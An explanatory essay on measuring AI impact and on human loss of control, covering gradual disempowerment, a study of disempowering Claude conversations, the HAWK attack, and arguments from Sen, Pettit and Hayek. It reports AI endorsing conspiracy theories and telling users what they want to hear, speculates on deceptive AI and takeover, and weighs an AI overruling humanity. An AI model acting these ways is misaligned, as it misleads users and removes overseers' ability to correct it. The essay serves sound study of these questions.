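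A takeover would require some AI systems to gain a great deal of power, and attainable utility preservation is meant to penalise gaining power. If Christiano's current view is right, a limit on the power of each AI would be more useful than his 2018 scenario suggested, provided developers can get the AI to respect it. He still worries about whether we would notice when things start to go wrong, and told Patel that our ways of assessing and governing risk are probably not mature enough for that.

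### Losing influence by no longer being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) work out a version of the slow scenario in detail. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. People influence these systems directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems need human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its leaders don't care about them.

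AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Firms replace workers because AI is cheaper or better, so people earn less and have less say as employees and customers. The government collects less of its revenue from wages, so it has less reason to represent the people who used to earn them. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which could give states more influence over what citizens think and make it harder for citizens to organise. Each change makes it easier for the others to continue.

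As with the family firm, every step can be sensible for whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that it isn't enough to make each AI do what its designers intend. They expect the loss of control to be global and permanent. They think it could lead to human extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes resources that the economy might put to other uses. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of control.

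In an online debate about the paper, one participant offered a simple model of the competitive pressure. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Team A should win because it has fewer restrictions, but its people may no longer be in charge by then.

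A critic replied that if B's AI is aligned, it can seek power exactly as A's does and still let B's people decide how to use the resources in the end. Keeping them alive would cost little, since feeding everyone on Earth takes only about 1 per cent of the world's income. The restriction would then hardly slow B down.

The critic accepted that B's position is much worse if nobody yet knows how to align the AI. Suppose B's natural lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and B spends one month on safety work that has an even chance of success. B now stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 1/3. The safety work must also succeed, so B's chance of winning is 1/6, compared with 1/2 if alignment had needed no extra work. The critic sees this as a one-time setback from making AI safe, and blames misalignment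 rather than gradual disempowerment. But B's people still lose most of their chance of staying in charge because they were careful.

### Everyone, or everyone except the owners

The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that some people would keep their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that people would still own the companies, land and machines. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to these owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. AI may produce most culture, but people with money would still decide what sells.

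The essay also argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would probably keep power if their AIs are aligned. Those AIs could advise them truthfully and warn them about what is coming. The group is also small enough to reach an agreement and has every reason to try. The likely result would be an extreme concentration of power. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

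This is a good objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose control. It is much less reassuring for anyone outside the small group, who would lose their influence either way. It also depends on the people in charge wanting truthful advice and acting on it.

The essay describes a scenario in which they don't. About 20 leading AI companies compete, along with several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the AIs for sale. AIs that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned turn out more profitable. The people who use them come to believe the incomplete alignment is fine, and buy AIs that play down the problem. Those who still want the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The essay's author found the scenario more convincing than expected.

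The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI may be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and leaving the big decisions to them may come to look like leaving them to a ten-year-old. An aligned AI might even increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want. On the value-based conception, the handover could therefore be a gain. On the epistemic conception, people also need to be able to follow what is happening and change course, which a ten-year-old can't do no matter how good the parents are.

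Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas historically people have also organised against new technologies, reinterpreted them and changed how they developed. He expects people to react to AI before it reaches the point these scenarios describe, perhaps through major social conflict, so events could take different paths or reverse. His objection is a reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict. In 2018, Christiano compared the belief that people wouldn't let things go wrong gradually to wishful predictions that there will be no wars or slow environmental disasters.

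### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The arguments so far are about the future. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how AI affects people's control today, from a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

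In their terms, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. For example, if someone asks whether their partner is manipulative, Claude might say yes without knowing, tell them to put self-protection before communication, or write an angry message that they send unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the study mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level.

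For beliefs, the levels range from mild potential, such as failing to correct a wrong statistic, to severe potential, such as confirming a delusion. For actions, they range from asking "should I send this now?" to leaving many decisions in different parts of life to the AI. The table combines approximate rates from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
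|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column counts conversations with moderate or severe potential in which the person seemed to have been affected. Some people adopted a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed and then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others sent a message Claude had written and came back to say they regretted it. Such signs appeared in about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and in about one in 50 with the same potential to distort actions.

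Even these cases aren't confirmed, because the researchers saw only what people typed. The true rates could be higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude, and someone with a false belief may never find out. But the effect is so rare that many of the cases could be errors even if only a small share of all ratings were wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

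The potential was concentrated in personal subjects. Roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. At 100 million conversations a day, even the low rate of severe potential for beliefs would affect about 76,000 of them.

### What users liked

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. The model may have changed, or what people were willing to tell it, or who left ratings. For example, if better models produce fewer complaints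 about simple failures, personal conversations will make up more of the ratings even if nothing else changes.

People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three types. When there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, their ratings fell below average. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

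This matters because developers use people's ratings to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to pick out helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave it up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the replies it rated highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so training on its ratings probably wouldn't remove them.

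Anthropic stresses that people usually asked for what they got, with questions like "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answer. Claude mostly went along with them rather than steering them. Requiring an AI only to avoid actions its user doesn't want would therefore not prevent most of these cases.

The study lacks the baseline an impact measure needs. Someone who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, who might have said yes just as readily. To measure Claude's effect, researchers would have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials for future work.

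### From one person to a society

The conversation study sometimes touches on gradual disempowerment but doesn't measure it. Someone who wrongly decides that their partner is manipulative may lose a great deal, while citizens have as much control over their government as before. A society could also lose control while its members have accurate beliefs. A worker whose job has gone to an AI may understand exactly why the government no longer listens but have no way to change that.

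Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AIs compete with people directly, teams of people and AIs will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams are more productive, but the people in them have handed their judgment over to the AIs, an increasing amount of important work will fail to reflect what anyone values. The study doesn't show whether this is happening, because the researchers couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next or trace the effects of that person's work on an economy.

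Their definition also excludes much of what happened to the family firm. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by this standard. The family may know that they can't run the firm without AI, and they may have wanted every handover. If so, the study's method would not identify disempowerment in any of the 60 conversations in which they agreed to the handovers.

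## Actions on which the definitions disagree, and the arguments for each

The family firm's handover to AI may be a gain on the value-based conception and a loss on the epistemic one. The table gives six more actions on which the definitions disagree, and its three right-hand columns show the parts of the epistemic conception separately. The last action is a real event. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, an experimental scheme for signing digital messages. The attack was found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

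| Action | Physical change | What people can achieve | Prediction | Understanding | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging lifeless matter in a distant galaxy | Enormous | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Confining everyone in comfort, on a timetable that never changes | Large | Disputed | Gain | Little change | Almost total loss |
| Running a useful machine whose design nobody can follow | Small | Gain | Disputed | Loss | Disputed |
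| Releasing a cure that upsets every forecast | Small at first | Gain | Loss | Little change | Gain |
| Secretly making animals suffer | Small | Disputed | Little change | Small loss | Little change |
| Publishing the attack on HAWK | Tiny | Gain | Disputed | Gain | Gain |

### The disputed entries

Moving stars that nobody will ever reach would not reduce people's ability to predict and steer their future, so it counts as an impact only under a physical measure. An AI that could do this would be alarming, but only because of what else it could do.

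Whether the confinement lowers what people can achieve depends on what they want. Someone who wants good food, company and music can still have all three, while someone who wants to sail round the world can't. Averaged over many random goals, the loss would be large.

Suppose a hospital program sets drug doses better than any doctor, in a way nobody can explain. After ten years of good results, the staff can predict that most patients will recover, but not which dose the program will choose tomorrow. They can switch it off but can't correct it, because they don't know what causes a bad dose.

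An AI might raise a farm's profits by a method that leaves the hens in constant pain, without people knowing. Turner's definition of impact can apply to any creature with goals, so a designer who includes the hens will record a heavy loss. A designer who includes only people will record a loss only if some of them care about hens and the designer measures their actual ability to get what they want. Measuring what they believe about that ability would miss the loss, because they think the hens are fine. On the epistemic conception, the loss is people's false belief about the farm, so it would be just as large if the AI were instead secretly playing music to the hens.

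### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature scheme lets your browser check that a website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude found, developed and checked an attack on it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

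Physically, the publication was only text and code on the internet. It harmed no users, because no system in use relied on HAWK. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the standards process on 29 July, the day after publication. The table shows a gain in steering because people found the weakness while they could still act on it easily.

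They also gained understanding. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that the team can now take the time to understand the ideas behind HAWK properly. Two other researchers had already come within one modest step of the attack, according to one of them, and a human reached similar results later that week. If that person would have succeeded anyway, the AI brought the discovery forward by only a few days, and every entry in the row is smaller when measured against a world without the AI.

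### Room to correct mistakes

One argument for the epistemic conception is that people may be wrong about what they value. An AI that had perfectly fulfilled the values of a slave-owning society, and made the result permanent, would have done terrible harm. If people can still foresee, understand and steer events, they can change course when they discover such a mistake.

Suppose an AI can organise a society in a permanent way or a changeable way. The permanent way is worth 10 points if people are right about their values and 0 if they are wrong. The changeable way is less efficient, so it is worth 9 if they are right. If they are wrong, it is worth 6 if they correct the mistake and 0 if they don't. With an 80 per cent chance that people are right, the permanent way is worth 8 on average. The changeable way is worth 7.2 + 1.2q, where q is the chance that people would correct a mistake, so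 it is better if q is above two-thirds.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* gives a reason to doubt that q is so high. The essay criticises a similar argument, that humanity should survive because it could later choose to stop existing if that turned out to be best. In the worst futures, people would probably lack the control or motivation to make that choice. Similarly, people may be least likely to correct their worst mistakes.

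Only half of this objection applies to a penalty for loss of control. The penalty is meant to keep people able to change course, so it addresses the lack of control. But it can't make them want to change course, and people who could stop a cruel practice may choose not to.

### Options that nobody uses

The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. In one of his examples, a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but could choose to eat. On this view, the comfortable confinement is a loss even for people who would have stayed at home anyway. Sen also warned that people who are deprived for a long time learn to want less. After 20 years of confinement, a measure of how well people can get what they want might therefore show no loss.

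Sen's argument mainly supports the steering part of the epistemic conception. It supports prediction and understanding only because people need them to use their options. For example, a free clinic is hardly an option for someone who doesn't know it exists.

Heitzig and Potham say the capability approach inspired their measure of power. They also note that philosophers have defended a duty to empower others by appealing to its consequences, to what people owe one another, and to the character of a good person. So the case for protecting people's control doesn't depend on any single moral theory.

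But Sen is concerned with options that people have reason to value, so somebody has to decide which options those are. Heitzig and Potham think a list of fundamental capabilities would be difficult to compile, so they count a wide range of possible goals instead, which is why ten lamps can be worth 10 bits. Sen's approach gives a good reason to care about options, but it still requires knowing something about human values.

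### Living at someone's mercy

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can lose freedom even when nobody takes away any of their options. On his account, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices without having to consider your interests or opinions. A pet with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to an AI far more intelligent than people. Even if the AI were friendly and never interfered, people would depend on its goodwill. Asking them what they wanted and then doing it wouldn't make them free. Governments also listen to their citizens, but citizens are free because they can contest a decision and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom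 is a strong reason to halt research that might create one.

Measures based on probabilities don't register this loss. Heitzig and Potham's measure, for example, depends on what the robot will actually do. If you can choose between four rooms, and the robot could lock any door but certainly won't, you have 2 bits of power. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it locks whichever door you want, you have about 1.97 bits. On Pettit's account, you have lost something in both cases, because the robot could lock the door.

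The epistemic conception matches Pettit's view only if steering includes steering the AI. People who can perfectly predict a friendly AI that never interferes with them can run their lives as before, but they can't overrule it. In practice they would probably lose some ability to predict as well. Sparrow points out that it's hard to make plans while worrying about how someone more powerful will react to them.

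Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the argument also applies to God, who could interfere in people's choices and whom nobody could overrule. If domination by a friendly superintelligence is bad enough that we should want the superintelligence not to exist, we should also want God not to exist. This objection will trouble religious readers more than others, and someone who agrees with Pettit can accept that conclusion about God.

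Luck also draws a comparison with parents, who have power over their children that the children can't contest. Removing that power would make good care impossible. Luck infers that domination can be acceptable for the right reasons, but admits that adults don't need care in the way children do. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. This doubt matters because people who can't overrule the AI couldn't correct their mistake if they had misjudged it.

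### Power that people can plan around

Hayek (1944) gave a political argument for protecting people's ability to predict. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that a government should act only under rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan accordingly. If officials instead decide each case on the circumstances of the moment, he thought, nobody can predict what they will do, so "the more the state 'plans,' the more difficult planning becomes for the individual." He compared fixed rules to signposts, and contrasted them with orders telling people which road to take.

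An AI that manages traffic could shorten drives on average and still leave some people worse off by making each drive harder to predict. Suppose that under fixed rules your drive to the station always takes 30 minutes. If the AI directed each car individually, your average would fall to 24 minutes, but any particular drive might take between 15 and 45. To be sure of catching your train, you would have to leave 15 minutes earlier.

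The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) traces this concern at least to John Locke, who feared living under other people's sudden and unknown wishes. It also lists a requirement close to the epistemic conception, that law should be public knowledge that people can study and use as a framework for their plans. But it calls Hayek's account overly simplistic and questions whether modern government could function without officials' discretion. An AI in a hospital would also need some discretion, since no set of fixed rules covers every patient.

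*Administrative Law's Virtues and Vices* (2018) quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz on police officers directing traffic and authorities granting licences, whose decisions make it hard for people to plan ahead. Raz accepts such decisions but wants open, stable, clear and general rules to guide them. An AI could adopt the same compromise by using its judgment within published limits.

Hayek also noticed that when a government follows general rules, people can predict what it will do, but it can't predict what will happen to each of them, because that depends on how they use their freedom. To foresee the exact effects of its actions on everyone, the government would have to leave them no choice. This suggests that an impact measure should score how well people can predict the AI, rather than how predictable the world is.

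That answers only part of the objection that an AI could make life predictable by locking everyone up, because people could predict the jailer too. A rule that everyone must stay indoors for life can be general, public and perfectly enforced. Hayek wanted rules that leave people free to pursue their own aims, but he also wrote that what a rule requires often matters less than whether it applies to everyone, as with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Raz keeps the rule of law separate from democracy, human rights and social justice, so a government could satisfy it and still be cruel.

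Under the epistemic conception, confining a person can count as harmful because it reduces their ability to steer, but a measure that combines prediction and steering into one total could miss this harm. Suppose you pick one of four rooms at random each evening. There are 2 bits of uncertainty about where you will be, and you have 2 bits of control over it. If the AI locks you in one room, both fall to 0. The gain in predictability cancels the loss of control, so the total doesn't change. A separate limit on each kind of loss would avoid this.

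### Whether control is worth anything in itself

A critic can accept most of these arguments and still say that control matters only for its results, such as letting people correct their mistakes and make plans that work. On this view, if an AI reliably gave people everything they would have got by steering, they would lose nothing that matters, just as a passenger loses nothing by being unable to steer a train that is going to the right place.

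Raz's own view of the rule of law has prompted a similar dispute. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife better for whatever it is used for. He is usually read as meaning that predictable power is only as good as its aims. On another reading, he also thought that predictable power always has some moral value, because it protects people's autonomy and dignity.

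Sen and Pettit give the critic a clearer answer, since both hold that a person can lose freedom even when the outcome stays the same. The comfortable confinement is weak evidence for their view. Many people would refuse it even if told it would give them everything they wanted, but they may not believe the promise, because it's hard to imagine a confinement that could never go wrong. They may be refusing out of a sensible fear of mistakes rather than a belief that control is valuable in itself.

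If human control matters only for its results, designers can lower the weight on an impact penalty as an AI proves reliable, and may eventually drop the penalty. If control matters in itself, they should keep some of the penalty however good the AI becomes. As long as nobody can verify an AI's values, both views favour a substantial penalty, so designers don't have to decide yet which view is right.

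### Handing over control on purpose

Some people would be glad to have less control. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said that people want AI to look after them like a family pet. More ordinarily, people let an accountant do their taxes or a surgeon decide where to cut. If an AI refused such work to protect people's control, it would override their choice to delegate it.

The usual reply is that people who delegate can take the job back. You still have most of your control if you could notice a reason to dismiss the accountant and then do so. Noticing takes some prediction and understanding, and dismissing takes steering, so all three parts of the epistemic conception help to distinguish delegation from loss of control. But this distinction can fade with time because, as with gradual disempowerment, people who stop doing a job may forget how to do it, which leaves their right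 to take it back of little use.

People sometimes want to limit their own future choices. A gambler can ask a casino to turn them away for a year, even if they later change their mind. They can no longer decide each evening whether to gamble there, but they gain control over how the year goes, so a measure of their control over the whole year could record a gain.

Someone who understands all this may still want to give up control for good. An impact measure probably shouldn't stop a person from making that choice about their own life. But an AI powerful enough to look after everyone who makes that choice would also have power over everyone who doesn't, without their consent.

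### Those who never had control

A newborn baby can't predict or understand events, and can hardly steer them, but pain still harms it. The same goes for the hens. If they have spent their whole lives in a small cage, the AI can hurt them without reducing their control. This seems to be the clearest case in which the epistemic conception gives the wrong answer.

Heitzig and Potham's measure includes only human power, so what happens to the hens would barely change it. Suppose a person has 1,000 possible goals, one of which is that no hen is in pain, and could reach any of them with certainty. If the AI makes that goal impossible, the person's power falls by 0.0014 bits.

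A designer could include in the measure what animals can do for themselves, such as move about or escape something painful. This would detect some cruelty, but not pain inflicted on an animal that already couldn't move. The other option, a separate rule against causing suffering, is more reliable, and it means accepting that loss of control is only one kind of harm.

Keeping people in control can also be bad for non-humans. Luck imagines a future in which technology makes humanity rich, decadent and afraid of rivals, so that people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. If the AI can never act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. Luck thinks an AI that stops the attack is better, even though it dominates people.

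This is a strong objection to the view that human control is always good. It's a much weaker reason to build an AI that can overrule people, because the AI could also overrule them when they were right. We know who is right in the story, but in reality people would have to trust the AI's judgment about other beings more than their own, with no way to reverse the decision.

### Discoveries that upset forecasts

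Most people welcome discoveries, even though discoveries often make the future harder to predict. Penalizing an AI for making the future less predictable could therefore discourage it from discovering anything important.

Part of the answer is that you can become less confident and more accurate at the same time. Suppose you gave each new signature scheme a 5 per cent chance of falling to an attack this year, then raised this to 30 per cent after the news about HAWK. Your uncertainty about each scheme, measured as entropy, goes up from 0.29 bits to 0.88. But your predictions may have improved. A forecast's *surprise* is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. If 30 per cent of the schemes fall, your average surprise is 0.88 bits per scheme with the new figure, whereas it would have been 1.35 with the old one. Whether HAWK's row shows a loss or a gain in prediction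 therefore depends on whether the designer measures entropy or average surprise.

The cure is harder to defend in this way because it makes the future less predictable. Suppose it is a pill that adds about 30 healthy years to most lives. Pension funds, hospitals and families would have to rethink their plans, and nobody could be sure how people would use the extra time. This fits Hayek's view that nobody can foresee the exact results of giving people new opportunities. The table shows that people would become less able to predict the future but more able to steer it, and most people would happily make that exchange.

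The loss still matters for how the AI releases the cure. Pension funds can adjust if the AI gives two years' notice, but some may go bankrupt if it releases the cure without notice. A designer could therefore penalise the AI for giving too little warning while leaving it free to make the discovery.

### An accelerator nobody can explain

Paul Christiano has described a case in which understanding and benefit conflict. An AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse in such cases, they give up much of what the AI could do for them. They also lose some ability to steer, because they can then choose only among things they understand.

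Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose a design that people understand is worth 60 points. The AI's design is worth 100 if it works, but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault. On average the AI's design is better if

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (cost of the fault) > 60

which is true when a fault would cost less than 700 points. A fault that only wasted the building budget might cost less than that. A fault that gave the AI lasting control of the laboratory would probably cost more.

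But people who can't follow the argument have to base the 5 per cent risk estimate on the AI's record or take the AI's word for it. The record helps only if the new design resembles earlier ones, and a deceptive AI could have behaved well until now. So understanding the argument is useful even to someone who cares only about results.

Christiano has worked on a method called *debate* that might make refusal unnecessary. One AI proposes a design, another tries to convince a human judge that the design is bad, and the two take turns responding. If the critic has three possible objections in each of ten rounds, there are 59,049 possible lines of argument. The judge hears only one, but the proposer must be ready for all of them because the critic chooses which to pursue.

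Christiano considered it an open question whether debate favours true answers over ones that are easy to defend. He imagined a judge who knows no calculus listening to two quantum physicists argue about an experiment. Even if the judge picks the right side, they won't understand the accelerator, but they will have a better reason to predict that it will work.

The attack on HAWK was easier to accept because it came with code that anyone could test by checking whether it recovered a key. Claude also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but it is still far too slow to run. Claude took a week to find this attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects that human checking may become the bottleneck as AI produces more research. People would then often face the accelerator choice,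 with a growing number of results that they could either use without understanding or leave alone.
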